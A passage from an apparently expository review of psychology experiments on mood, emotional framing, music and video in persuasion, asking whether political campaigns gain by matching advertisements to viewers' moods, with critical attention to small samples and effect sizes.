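|---|---|---|---|
| Both fit the mood | 5.17 | 5.40 | −0.23 |
| One fits | 5.48 | 4.76 | 0.72 |
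| Neither fits | 5.85 | 4.43 | 1.42 |

Scrutiny disappeared when both traits fitted the mood and was highest when neither did. Mood alone had no reliable effect on scrutiny, contrary to the mood-as-information view. The students' lists of thoughts showed the same pattern, but just short of statistical significance.

This is good evidence that a fit with the audience's mood can reduce scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that it makes people easier to persuade. Averaged across the strong and weak arguments, opinion of the tunnel was about 5.3 when both traits fitted and 5.1 when neither did. The fit raised opinion by about one point when the arguments were weak and lowered it by about 0.7 when they were strong, much as in the invented example. It would also be a strange tactic for the gloomy half of the audience, since a campaign would have to present its own spokesman as unpopular and dishonest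 to reduce their scrutiny.

Expectations can also concern the position a message takes. *Mood and Processing of Proattitudinal and Counterattitudinal Messages* (Ziegler, 2013) reports two studies in which people in a bad mood examined a message more closely if they already agreed with it, and people in a good mood if they disagreed. The messages were unlikely to affect anyone's mood much. *Mood and Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Ziegler, Schlett and Aydinli, 2013) reports an experiment that reconciled this theory with the hedonic contingency view. Participants read an unwelcome message with or without a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. Without the threat, sad people examined the message less thoroughly than happy people did. With the threat, they examined it no more thoroughly than happy people did.

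Ziegler's results appear to conflict with Bless's. Bless's sad students considered an unwelcome fee increase carefully, but Ziegler's sad participants paid little careful attention to unwelcome messages. Handley and Lassiter's idea about accidental hints might explain the difference, but they proposed it to reconcile other experiments.

It is also unclear how the theory applies to the Fidesz execution video. A gloomy Fidesz supporter would agree with the video's conclusion, which should increase scrutiny, but would also expect its bleak tone, which should reduce scrutiny. Ziegler's experiments varied the speaker and the position, so we can't tell from them which expectation would have the stronger effect.

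### Moods that change opinions directly

A mood can change people's opinions without changing how closely they scrutinize a message. Petty, Schumann and colleagues (1993), in *Positive Mood and Persuasion*, studied this by comparing good and neutral moods, both when people were likely to think a lot and when they were likely to think little. One experiment compared people with a high and a low need for cognition. The other was the pen experiment described earlier, in which some participants expected to choose a free pen afterwards and others a free brand of coffee. Only those expecting a pen had much reason to study the advertisement.

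In both experiments, as reported earlier for the pen, a good mood improved attitudes whether or not people were thinking hard, but it worked through their thoughts only when they were. The researchers inferred this difference from path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of the link between two measurements is accounted for by a third.

The finding that mood affected attitudes is more secure than the finding about how it did so. The researchers controlled participants' moods but only recorded their thoughts, and people who already like a pen may list more favorable thoughts about it. Albarracín and Kumkale cite a study in which listed thoughts seemed to reflect people's overall attitudes more than how they had processed the message. Because no participants were in a bad mood, the experiments also can't show whether a bad mood would have lowered attitudes in the same two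 ways.

Albarracín and Kumkale's experiments are the most informative about inattentive audiences, because they included people both distracted and uninterested. The researchers told students that the study was about how people exchange information in places such as coffee shops. Each student wrote a letter to a friend about something that had made them extremely happy or extremely angry, then drank either Coke or bitter tonic water. The researchers chose anger over sadness because earlier work had found that anger affects thinking much as happiness does. Tiedens and Linton's certainty theory also predicts this. Using anger made it easier to separate a mood's pleasantness from its effect on scrutiny, but it also means that the bad mood differed from the one in Bless's experiments.

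The students then read a newsletter of about 650 words on whether their university should introduce comprehensive exams, a question on which they expected a referendum. Some heard quiet café noise as they read, and others heard a loud recording of a male student trying to get to know a female student. Some believed that they would have to take the exams themselves, and others believed that only future students would. Students with quiet noise and a personal stake should have thought the most about the newsletter, students with neither the least, and students with only one of the two an amount in between.

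The first experiment, with 162 students, used a newsletter in favour of the exams, and the second, with 164, used one against them. The table shows how much more the happy students agreed with the newsletter than the angry ones did, on a scale from −5 to 5. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Reading conditions | Newsletter for the exams | Newsletter against the exams |
|---|---|---|
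| Quiet, personal stake (most thought) | −1.2* | −0.4 |
| Quiet, no stake | 1.2* | 1.1* |
| Noisy, personal stake | 1.3* | 0.8* |
| Noisy, no stake (least thought) | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Mood shifted opinions in its own direction only when participants thought a moderate amount. The overall pattern was clear in the first experiment and borderline in the second (p = 0.06). A smaller experiment with 80 students varied only the noise and found a mood effect of 0.9 points at the middle of three noise levels and almost none at the other two.

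The students' votes followed a similar pattern. In a straw vote at the end of the first experiment, about half of the happy students with no stake and no noise voted for the exams, compared with about a fifth of the angry ones. Among students with noise and no stake, mood made no difference.

In the second experiment, a good mood made students agree more with the newsletter against the exams, so they must have associated the pleasant feeling with the newsletter's advice and not with the exams. If voters respond the same way, an advertisement that attacks an opponent should do better with people who are already cheerful. Campaigns that pair attacks with gloom seem to expect the opposite. However, these moods came from a letter and a drink. If the advertisement itself produces the feeling, voters may associate that feeling with the opponent.

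### Why the least attentive students ignored their mood

In their third experiment, Albarracín and Kumkale tested their two stages, noticing a feeling and dismissing it, on 140 students with no personal stake. They asked half the students to pay attention to their feelings while reading the newsletter and to separate their reactions to it from moods that had other causes.

Without these instructions, mood changed opinions by 1.3 points among students who read in quiet and by −0.2 among those who read in noise, as before. With the instructions, the effect in quiet disappeared (−1.0, not significant), while the effect in noise rose to 1.5. Apparently, the distracted students could notice their mood when someone pointed it out but couldn't set it aside. These results are hard to explain only by how much people think, because the same instructions had opposite effects in the two groups.

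The explanation for the most thoughtful students is less certain. They may have been too absorbed in the newsletter to notice their mood, and Albarracín and Kumkale concede that they cannot conclusively rule this out. But in that case mood should have had no effect, whereas in the first experiment the happy students who read in quiet and had a stake in the issue agreed significantly less than the angry ones. This looks more like overcorrection for mood. Albarracín and Kumkale describe a similar result in a study by Isbell and Wyer, whose participants read about a fictitious political candidate. Those who had to decide whether to vote for the candidate gave lower ratings when they were in a good mood.

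In support of the ELM, Petty and Briñol cite a review by Greifeneder, Bless and Pham that identified a dozen studies in which feelings were more likely to have a simple, direct effect when people were thinking little. Albarracín and Kumkale reply that most such experiments compare only two levels of thought. Researchers can't tell from such a comparison whether the "low" group was at the bottom of the range or somewhere in the middle, where both theories predict that moods matter.

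This is a fair criticism of the older designs. To explain why mood worked in both of the pen conditions, Albarracín and Kumkale suggest that everyone in that experiment was thinking a moderate amount, which may be true, since few people care deeply about pens. But if researchers can decide after seeing the results which groups were "moderate", the two-stage model becomes as hard to refute as the ELM. Experiments with three or more levels, fixed in advance, avoid this problem, and the one with 80 students is a small example.

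### From the laboratory to the feed

A person who scrolls through a feed with the television on and has no interest in the election is like the students who heard noise and had no personal stake. Based on Albarracín and Kumkale's evidence, the mood left by the previous video should hardly affect how that person judges the next one.

Yet even those students were probably more attentive than many people scrolling on their phones. Researchers supervised the participants, most of whom spent about three minutes on the newsletter. The students with noise and no stake still took in some of the content. They expected much better results from the exams after reading strong arguments than after weak ones, and about 60% voted for the exams, compared with 30% after weak arguments. For people who think even less than these students did, the two-stage model predicts even less influence from an incidental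 mood and the ELM predicts more. These data support neither prediction.

Incidental mood seems more likely to affect someone who watches a video to the end without caring much about the election. This viewer resembles the students who had no distractions and no personal stake, and whose mood changed both their opinions and their votes. A campaign might also influence distracted viewers by making them notice how they feel, as explicit instructions did in the third experiment. Dramatic music could have the same effect, but it is less explicit than those instructions and might just replace the viewer's existing mood with a new one.

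These experiments used small groups of students. Albarracín and Kumkale had between 7 and 14 people in each combination of conditions. Ziegler and Diehl analysed 133 people in 16 groups, or about eight per group, and individual opinions typically varied by about 1.1 points around a group's average on the seven-point scale. The difference between two groups of eight has a standard error of about 0.55 points (1.1 × √(2/8)), so comparing them would usually miss a real difference of half a point. The main comparisons combine several groups and are more precise. Still, a finding of "no effect" in these studies often rules out only a large effect, including the finding that mood didn't matter among the least attentive students. Statistically significant effects in experiments this small also tend to be overestimates.

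The moods were also mild. On Ziegler and Diehl's nine-point scale, where 9 is the happiest, the happy students averaged 7.0 and the sad ones 4.1, only slightly below the midpoint. Schwarz and colleagues note that severe depression can reduce people's motivation to think, and that a bad event in real life may occupy more of their attention than one in an experiment, because they have to deal with its consequences. A Hungarian parent afraid of war may therefore read less carefully than a student who has just written about a sad memory, even if mildly sad students read carefully.

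Few participants probably had firm opinions about a tunnel in Antwerp, but many voters have firm opinions about parties. Albarracín and Kumkale accept that people may recall an existing attitude as soon as they recognise the topic and consider nothing else. For example, a voter who recognises the party logo in the first second of a video may have made up their mind before the music starts. Albarracín and Kumkale saw no sign of such recall when they compared familiar and unfamiliar arguments, but they call for a more direct test.

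The timing of the measurements also made an effect of mood more likely to appear. Albarracín and Kumkale's students gave their opinions and voted straight after reading, in the same session as the letter and the drink. In a real referendum they would have voted after the mood had worn off, and the straw vote can't show how many of the happy students would still have voted the same way.

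## Laboratory experiments on fitting a message to the audience's mood

Most of the experiments on scrutiny varied people's moods and the strength of the arguments, but not the emotional content of the message. A test of audience matching has to vary that content as well.

### Sad and angry readers

*Discrete Emotions and Persuasion* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2004) reports the experiment closest to the prediction. In this experiment, described earlier, sad or angry readers were persuaded more when the consequences of rejecting a policy fitted their emotion. Sadness and anger are both unpleasant, so a general spillover of bad feeling couldn't explain why the two groups responded better to different messages. Petty and Briñol review the experiment but don't give the size of the difference.

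The proposed cause, that the matching consequences seem more likely, is based on earlier work. In four studies, *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) found that sadness made people judge sad events more likely, and anger made them judge infuriating events more likely.

Suppose a message warns that a children's hospice will close unless voters approve a tax, and that a reader who was certain of this would move 20 points towards the tax. A reader who thinks the closure is 40% likely moves 8 points. If sadness raises that estimate to 50%, the reader moves 10 points, so the match has increased q, the pull of the arguments in the earlier formula, by 2 points. The formula multiplies q by elaboration (e), so the match adds 1.6 points when readers are attentive (e = 0.8) and only 0.6 when they aren't (e = 0.3).

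The results fit this account. Participants' estimates of the consequences' likelihood statistically explained the effect of matching. The effect appeared only in people with a high need for cognition, which puts it outside the peripheral route. These results call for some caution because researchers can't assign people a need for cognition, and those who score high on it may differ in other ways too.

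It is also unclear whether the match helped or the mismatch hurt. A grant summary on the research database Grantome describes a similar study with a third group in a neutral mood, which could help settle the question.

A message can also suit people's mood without expressing the same emotion. Petty and Briñol describe an experiment by Rucker and Petty in which people chose between two holiday resorts, one advertised as full of activity and the other as relaxing. Neither advertisement was angry or sad, but angry people preferred the active resort and sad people the relaxing one, presumably because anger is an energetic state and sadness a passive one. By this logic, a campaign might do better to offer angry voters action and sad voters calm than to send them videos that express their mood.

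### Benefits for the cheerful, or costs?

A campaign can usually describe the same choice by the benefits of acting, which psychologists call a gain frame, or by the harms of not acting, which they call a loss frame. "Vote for us and the hospital will stay open" is a gain frame, and "If you don't vote for us, the hospital will close" is a loss frame. A simple matching rule would show gain frames to cheerful people and loss frames to gloomy people.

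Wegener, Petty and Klein found support for this rule in 1994. Happy participants were more persuaded than sad ones by a message about the good results of adopting a policy, and less persuaded by a message about the bad results of rejecting it. As in DeSteno's experiment, the effect appeared among people with a high need for cognition, and the perceived likelihood of the consequences accounted for it.

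Keller, Lipkus and Rimer (2003), in *Affect, Framing, and Persuasion*, found the reverse. They recruited 85 women aged 40 to 70 through a women's resource centre and had each spend 15 minutes writing about a happy or sad event in her life. The women then read a booklet on mammograms. One version described the benefit of early detection, saying that breast cancer found early is more likely to be curable. The other warned that breast cancer not found early is less likely to be curable. Happy women were more persuaded by the warning, and sad women by the benefit.

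Keller and colleagues attribute the conflict to the size of the stakes. In the 1994 experiment, the loss was missing out on a hypothetical scheme for part-time work at a university, whereas breast cancer can kill. When a loss is serious, they argue, happy people pay attention to it because they have more to lose, while sad people can't cope with more bad news and prefer something that lifts their mood. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their participants and subject matter, and neither compared small stakes with large ones. The measurements also differed. Keller and colleagues asked women how likely they were to get breast cancer, whereas the 1994 explanation depends on how likely the consequences in the message seem, such as finding a cancer too late.

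If the explanation is right, frightening videos like the Hungarian war videos would persuade cheerful viewers more than gloomy ones, because a father's death is much more like cancer than like a lost part-time job. A campaign facing a worried public would do better to talk about the peace it will keep.

In *Fear, Anger, Fruits, and Veggies* (2011), Gerend and Maner suspected that such conflicts arise because researchers lump unpleasant emotions together. They had 133 students write about something that made them very scared or very angry, then read a pamphlet on either the benefits of eating fruit and vegetables or the risks of not eating them. Two weeks later, the students reported how much of these foods they had been eating.

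Frightened students who had read about the risks reported 3.5 servings a day, compared with 2.7 for those who had read about the benefits. Angry students reported more servings after reading about the benefits (2.9) than about the risks (2.2), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Gerend and Maner had predicted both results because frightened people look out for threats, while angry people feel certain and in control and pay more attention to rewards.

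Students in the two matched groups increased their intake by 0.95 servings a day from the start of the study, and those in the mismatched groups by 0.46. This is the only one of these experiments that measured an outcome long after the emotion had gone, so it offers some evidence that a match can have lasting effects. However, the students estimated their own diets with a single question. They also all read a pamphlet in one of the two emotional states, so the study can't show whether the matches helped compared with a neutral state.

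The table lists which message did better in each experiment.

| Audience | More persuasive message | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | Benefits of acting | Wegener, Petty and Klein |
| Happy | Costs of not acting | Keller and colleagues |
| Sad | Benefits of acting | Keller and colleagues |
| Sad or angry | Costs that fit the emotion | DeSteno and colleagues |
| Afraid | Costs of not acting | Gerend and Maner |
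| Angry | Benefits of acting (borderline result) | Gerend and Maner |

DeSteno and colleagues' angry participants responded well to a message about costs, while Gerend and Maner's responded better to one about benefits. These results can be reconciled because the experiments described different kinds of costs. DeSteno and colleagues compared infuriating costs with sad ones. The costs in Gerend and Maner's pamphlet were chronic diseases, which are more frightening than infuriating. Neither of their messages matched the students' anger, so angry students may have preferred the one about benefits only because the one about costs suited them less. Neither experiment compared an infuriating cost with a benefit, which is the choice a campaign with an angry audience would face.

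### Stories and programmes

All of these messages were text. In the experiment described earlier, Martin and colleagues also found that people in a sad mood rate sad stories more highly than happy people do, and Petty and Briñol point to a related analysis of fear and horror stories. A gloomy public may therefore finish, like and share a gloomy campaign video because they think it is a good video. The campaign could mistake this response for proof that matching works, even if nobody had changed their mind about the candidate.

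Davis's (2000) doctoral thesis, *The Role of Discrete Emotions in Advertising Context Effects*, comes closest to the situation of an advertisement in a feed. Davis showed 148 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania a happy or sad clip from a television programme, followed by happy or sad public service announcements against drugs. Davis predicted that happy announcements would be more persuasive after the happy clip and sad ones after the sad clip, but found little evidence of this. Students did process the announcements more centrally after the sad clip and more peripherally after the happy one, in line with the mood-as-information view.

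The absence of a matching effect isn't conclusive, because an experiment with about 74 students in matched conditions and 74 in mismatched ones would miss a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations about one time in three. But there is good reason to expect a weaker effect from Davis's design than from DeSteno's. On DeSteno's account, the mood has to match the consequences a message describes, and a sad announcement doesn't necessarily describe sad consequences. Davis did find some evidence that the content of the announcements, as opposed to their emotion, interacted with the mood of the programme. This would fit DeSteno's account, but the result is too vague to count for much. The evidence is weakest for soundtracks and colour, the parts of a video that a campaign can vary most easily.

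### How much matching helps in general

Too few experiments have matched messages to moods to give a reliable average, but hundreds have matched them to people's motives. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 of these experiments, with 206,482 participants. In a typical experiment, people who volunteer in order to meet others might read about networking, and those who want to help society might read about the good they would do.

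Matched messages were more persuasive by an average of r = .20, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If one person saw a matched message and another saw the comparison message, the first would be more persuaded about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a large effect for a technique that changes only the wording or theme of a message.

The meta-analysis's results may apply only partly to moods, because they concern goals, needs and values, which are usually more stable than a mood and more closely connected with what a person wants. Matching to other characteristics, such as age or beliefs about health, has mostly produced average effects below r = .10. Moods could belong with either group. Anger makes people want something, as Gerend and Maner argue, but mild gloom from the previous video may have little to do with what the viewer wants.

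Even for motives, matching effects vary a lot around the average. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect about half of all matching effects to be r = .20 or more, and about a tenth to be −.20 or less, meaning that the matched message does clearly worse. A campaign therefore can't assume that its own matched video will have the average effect.

The advantage of matching also depends on what the matched message is compared with. Matched messages had an advantage of r = .30 over messages that conflicted with a person's motives, but only .17 over generic messages. A campaign choosing between tailored videos and one good video for everybody should expect an advantage closer to .17. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* warns that much of the difference between matched and mismatched messages can come from mismatching making a message less persuasive. This warning applies fully to the mood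 experiments, most of which compare a matched message with a mismatched one.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little sign that journals' preference for positive results had inflated the overall average. They were suspicious only of tests for interactions, which check whether a message's effect depends on who receives it, because an unusual number of those results had only just reached statistical significance. Experiments on mood matching depend on these tests and are small, with 85 or 133 participants.

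### How matching can backfire

Teeny and colleagues reviewed research on matching a message's content, source and setting to its audience, and they treat backfiring as a real effect that needs explaining. One explanation is that a match can make a message seem relevant, which leads people to scrutinize it more, much as happy students looked closely at the uplifting version of the tuition plan. If a candidate has no plan, a cheerful video could therefore make cheerful voters more likely to notice.

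Another danger is that people notice their mood's influence and correct for it. Petty and Briñol cite the likelihood studies by DeSteno and colleagues as examples of this correction. A message that openly mentions how the viewer feels would be especially risky.

A match can also make people defensive. Agrawal and Duhachek (2010), in *Emotional Compatibility and the Effectiveness of Antidrinking Messages*, studied advertisements that evoke guilt or shame. In a pilot study with 75 people, they varied whether other people in the advertisement watched the drinker's behaviour or suffered its consequences. Their main finding was that people who already felt guilty or ashamed resisted advertisements that evoked the same emotion. Apparently, intensifying a painful emotion about oneself makes people want to reject the message.

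Agrawal, Menon and Aaker (2007) found a related pattern in messages that described the consequences of illness for either the reader or the reader's family. Some emotions are mainly about oneself and others are about other people, so an emotion can be compatible with one version or the other. Compatibility helped people process the message when the emotion was pleasant but hindered them when it was unpleasant.

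These results are hard to reconcile with DeSteno's, in which matching an unpleasant mood helped. One difference is that the drinking advertisements implicated the viewer and the illness messages threatened the viewer or the viewer's family, while DeSteno's participants read about what would happen if a policy failed. An attack advertisement gives an angry voter someone else to be angry at, so it probably carries less risk than an advertisement that shames people for not voting. The Hungarian videos are harder to classify because they blame politicians but also threaten the viewer's family with death, and a frightened person might reject that kind of message.

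### Knowing how a viewer feels

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers created the mood a few minutes before showing the message. A campaign that matches its videos to viewers' moods has to find out how each viewer feels when the video plays. For a match like DeSteno's, it has to tell sadness from anger, not just detect a bad mood.

The meta-analysis found smaller average effects when experimenters knew less about the audience's motive. The average was r = .22 when they created the motive or otherwise controlled it, .17 when they measured it with a questionnaire, and .14 when they guessed it from something like a person's nationality. The gap between measuring and guessing could be due to chance, so guessing may be no worse than measuring. But nationality rarely changes, while a mood that a campaign guesses correctly can change within two videos.

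Even a strong clue about someone's mood can mislead. In Keller and colleagues' experiment, women who had just spent 15 minutes writing about a sad event rated their mood 4.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 11 (standard deviation 3.1). If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about three in ten of these women rated their mood above the midpoint. Software that can detect only that a sad video played to the end has a much weaker clue, because the viewer may have been moved or curious, or may have put the phone down.

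Such errors matter more if mismatching hurts. In the earlier example, matched messages beat mismatched ones by 6 points. If matching gains 2 points over a neutral message and mismatching loses 4, a campaign that identifies the mood correctly 80% of the time gains 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points over showing everyone the neutral message. A campaign that is right 60% of the time loses 0.4 points, even though it does better than a coin toss between two moods. The break-even accuracy is 67%. If matching instead gains 4 points and mismatching loses 2, the break-even accuracy is 33%, and a campaign that is right 60% of the time gains 1.6 points. A campaign can't know which of these situations it is in without experiments that include a neutral message.

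The example also assumes that every viewer is in one mood or the other. If only three in ten are, and the rest respond the same way to every version, the 0.8 points shrink to about 0.2 across the whole audience.

Asking people how they feel would be more accurate. Keller and colleagues did this in their second experiment instead of creating a mood, and found the same pattern as in the first. This suggests that everyday moods can matter as well as artificial ones. But few people fill in a questionnaire before watching a campaign video, and answering one would remind them of their mood, which could encourage them to discount it.

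A campaign could also place its advertisements next to material that puts most people in a particular mood, such as a sad film or news of a disaster, without knowing anything about individual viewers. This is more realistic than reading each viewer's mood, and more precise than choosing viewers by town, as Not our war did. But Davis simulated this approach with little success.

The remaining option is to create the mood in the advertisement. In the meta-analysis, matching to a situation, which includes motives that researchers had just brought to mind, worked slightly better than matching to a person's own characteristics (r = .22 against .17). Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues suggest putting the prompt inside the message, so that nobody has to be assessed. A campaign video could open with a scene that makes viewers angry and then describe an infuriating consequence of the opponent's plans.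 The campaign could show everyone the same video, so it would not need AI to produce a version for each mood. However, DeSteno's participants were already angry when they began to read, and viewers of the video would know exactly what had made them angry.

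## Trials of music, pictures and video in campaign advertising

Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, tested advertisements that create their own mood with music and pictures. The experiments took place during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts, between Scott Harshbarger, the attorney general, and Patricia McGovern, a former state senator. Voters couldn't choose by party, and only 30% of the participants could name the candidate they planned to vote for.

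### The same words with and without music

Brader told the 286 participants that the study was about what people learn from television news. They watched about 12 minutes of a local news programme. Its commercial break included a political advertisement, shown after spots for a restaurant chain, a coffee brand and a car maker. Nobody supervised them, and some had children in the room, so they watched much as people do at home.

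Some participants saw an advertisement with an optimistic script about good news in their neighbourhood, and others saw one with a gloomy script about young people in danger. Both scripts went on to compare the candidates. The plain version of each advertisement had neutral pictures of towns and government buildings and no music. For the emotional versions, Brader added uplifting music and warm, colourful pictures of children to the optimistic script, and tense, discordant music and grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use to the gloomy one.

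The table shows how the emotional version of each script changed viewers' answers compared with the plain version. The enthusiasm experiment had 116 participants and the fear experiment 118. An asterisk marks a difference that Brader reports as statistically significant.

| Outcome | Enthusiasm cues | Fear cues |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the campaign (scale from 0 to 1) | +0.10* | −0.02 |
| Definitely intended to vote | +29 points* | +8 points |
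| Kept the same preference | +16 points* | −8 points |
| Switched to the advertisement's sponsor | −10 points | +26 points* |
| Remembered the advertisement and its sponsor | +6 points | −6 points |
| Remembered a related news story | −13 points | +21 points* |
| Remembered unrelated news stories | +15 points* | −4 points |

The fear cues persuaded people, while the enthusiasm cues made people more eager to vote and more certain of the candidate they already preferred. The enthusiasm cues also had this effect on the opponent's supporters, so showing an uplifting advertisement to everyone would also have strengthened the opponent's support. If emotional advertising worked by simple association, the uplifting music should have persuaded undecided viewers.

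The size of the fear effect is much less certain than its direction. With so few people, the 26-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 42 points. A difference must also be about 16 points or more to be statistically significant in this experiment. If the true effect were 4 points, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it at least fourfold.

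The fear was also mild. On a four-point scale of anxiety, viewers of the frightening version averaged 1.00 and viewers of the plain version 0.56. Brader asked about feelings only at the end, when some of the anxiety may have worn off. Because the music and pictures were always used together, the experiment can't show what effect either would have had alone.

### Did fear make viewers more attentive?

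Brader's explanation comes from the theory of affective intelligence, which Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen developed from election surveys. In this theory, enthusiasm signals that things are going well and that people can rely on habit, while anxiety interrupts the habit and makes them look for information. A frightening advertisement should therefore persuade people because they are more attentive to the choice, whereas in the popular version of the prediction, emotional cues work because people are less attentive.

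The clearest evidence for this is that more viewers of the frightening version remembered a related news story, a short preview of a report on elementary schools. They remembered unrelated stories about as often as other viewers did, so fear seems to have directed their attention to the subject of the threat, not just made them more alert. They also named slightly more issues they wanted to hear about, but this difference was not statistically significant.

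Brader also used a statistical model to estimate how much different factors contributed to viewers' choice of candidate. Their earlier preference accounted for 21% of the total contribution among those who saw the plain gloomy advertisement and 2% among those who saw the frightening version. With the frightening version, views of the candidates' positions and personal qualities counted for much more. Enthusiasm had the opposite effect, raising the share of the earlier preference from 14% to 37%.

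This apparent careful reconsideration has a simpler explanation. Participants rated the candidates' positions and qualities after seeing the advertisement, so a viewer whom the ominous music had put off McGovern could have marked her down on crime, education and leadership without thinking hard about any of them. Those ratings would then predict the vote well, as carefully considered ratings would.

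Brader did not vary argument quality, the usual way to test whether viewers scrutinize arguments, and viewers of the frightening version were no better at remembering the advertisement itself. Fear therefore seems to have increased attention to the subject, but the experiment can't show whether viewers examined the arguments more closely. It also gives no sign that they disengaged. In a 2006 book on the same research, Brader reports that emotional appeals influenced politically informed citizens more than less involved ones, which also fits poorly with the idea that such appeals work mainly on people who aren't thinking.

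Extra attention doesn't always help the advertiser. *(How) did attack advertisements increase Affordable Care Act enrollments?* reports a randomised experiment in which 300 people saw positive or negative advertisements about the US health insurance law or a set of school standards. Attack advertisements made people curious enough to look for more information, and what they learned increased their support for the policy under attack. A campaign that uses fear to promote a weak argument could therefore lead people to information that undermines it.

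### Later tests of emotional appeals

Voters in Brader's primary could not choose by party label, but in most elections they can. *Emotional Campaigning in Politics* found that when political advertisements moved people or made them angry, the effect on support depended on whether the advertisement came from the viewer's own party. This held even when viewers were only guessing which party had made it. A moving video with an unclear sponsor could therefore raise support for a rival, because viewers may credit it to the party they already like.

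Brader also wondered whether an appeal works best when it matches feelings that viewers already have. Roseman, Abelson and Ewing had studied this question in 1986 with political brochures from social and religious organisations. *The Role and Effects of Discrete Emotion in Negative Political Advertising* (Underhill, 2006) reports that they found appeals to pity and anger more effective with readers who were in a matching emotional state, but that frightened readers preferred hopeful messages. This supports audience matching for pity and anger but contradicts it for fear, which the Hungarian war videos relied on. It also conflicts with Gerend and Maner's finding that frightened students responded better to a pamphlet about risks, although a pamphlet about vegetables offers an easy way to reduce the risk, and a warning about war may not.

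Underhill went on to test whether negative political messages that evoke anger, guilt and fear persuade people differently, with mixed results.

### Music that fits the message

In Brader's experiments, the music and pictures always suited the words. Brader considered pairing frightening music with the optimistic script but rejected the idea because the result would have seemed unrealistic. The experiments therefore tested the effect of adding suitable cues to a plain advertisement, not the effect of matching the cues to the words. To test matching, a researcher would have to pair each kind of music with each script and check whether the matched versions are more persuasive than the mismatched ones.

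Most of the relevant research concerns consumer products. Park and Young (1986) compared commercials with and without background music. The music improved attitudes to the brand among viewers with little interest in the product, but distracted viewers who were trying to evaluate it. This fits the ELM well, since music served as a cue for the first group and interfered with the second group's thinking. However, the study only compared music with no music, so it doesn't show whether music that fits does better than music that clashes.

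MacInnis and Park (1991) varied how well the music fit the advertisement and whether it had ties to viewers' emotional memories. Fit affected how both involved and uninvolved viewers took in the message and how they felt about the advertisement. In a related experiment with radio advertisements, Kellaris, Cox and Cox (1993) found that when music attracted attention, listeners took in the message better if the music brought to mind thoughts that agreed with the message than if it brought to mind thoughts that didn't.

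These studies suggest that music that fits the message mainly helps listeners understand it. A nervous tune behind a warning about crime repeats the warning's meaning, while a cheerful tune gives listeners something else to work out. But someone may understand and remember every claim in an advertisement because the music fitted, and still accept them all without question. To find out whether fit also lowers scrutiny, researchers would have to combine matching and clashing music with strong and weak arguments.

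If fit works by aiding understanding, it could hurt a campaign with weak arguments, because viewers would see the weakness more easily. The popular prediction rests on the opposite assumption, that viewers will overlook weaknesses in a video's argument when its words, pictures and sound all agree.

Newer research on politics is mostly about what each channel communicates. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) reanalyses ratings of 627 short speeches from the Canadian parliament. Some raters had read transcripts and others had watched video. The two groups largely agreed on whether a speech was positive or negative (r = 0.71), but hardly at all on how emotionally intense it was (r = 0.12). Viewers must therefore have judged intensity mostly from voices, faces and gestures.

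Pictures can also change what people judge a candidate on. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* describes an experiment in which Druckman had people either watch the 1960 debate between Kennedy and Nixon or only listen to it. Those who watched relied more on the candidates' personal traits. Brader similarly found that music and pictures changed what viewers based their choice on, but neither experiment varied whether the channels agreed with each other.

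### How much does video add to text?

A video combines all the emotional cues, so comparing it with its transcript suggests how much they can add in total. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that made this comparison, with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips. The first used 48 professional political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage. The second used 24 widely watched YouTube clips about COVID-19.

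For each clip, some participants watched the video, others read a transcript that also described the important visual details, and a third group saw neither. The researchers then asked whether the event in the clip had really happened, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college. They also asked whether participants agreed with the message, in this case that public college should be free.

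| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message: video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message: text over no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The figures are in standard deviations. About 57% of the time, a person who watched a clip would be more convinced that the event had happened than a person who read its transcript, but the viewer would agree more with the message only 52 or 53% of the time. Across the clips, video's largest advantage on agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage on belief. A viewer who dislikes a policy gets no new reason to support it from seeing Sanders promise it, even though the video leaves little doubt that he made the promise.

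Video still accounts for a large share of the total effect. Adding the two rows on agreement gives a total of about 0.15 standard deviations for the political advertisements, of which 0.08 came from showing them as video. For the COVID-19 clips, the total was 0.25, of which 0.11 came from video. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that as much as half of video's persuasive effect comes from something other than the information in it. They can't tell whether this was the music, the faces, the editing or the speaker's voice, so any effect of an advertisement's emotional soundtrack must be part of an advantage of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

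Video's advantage over text could be smaller or larger in a feed than in these experiments. A word-for-word transcript is dull to read, and a well-written article would probably have narrowed the gap. But participants also had to pass a test showing that they were watching and listening, and those with the transcript had nothing else to look at. People scrolling through a feed may stop for a video and skip a paragraph of text, which would widen the gap. According to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*, Wittenberg later investigated whether video's real strength is capturing and holding attention. If it is, emotional music and pictures may matter more for getting a message seen than for getting it accepted. All 72 clips contained genuine footage, so the experiments don't show how AI-made video compares with text.

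### The normal size of advertising effects

Brader's 26-point effect is far outside the range found in later, larger trials. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran the same experiment in each of 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each week, they showed 1,000 or 2,000 people either one or two current campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance advertisement. In total, they made 59 comparisons with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people.

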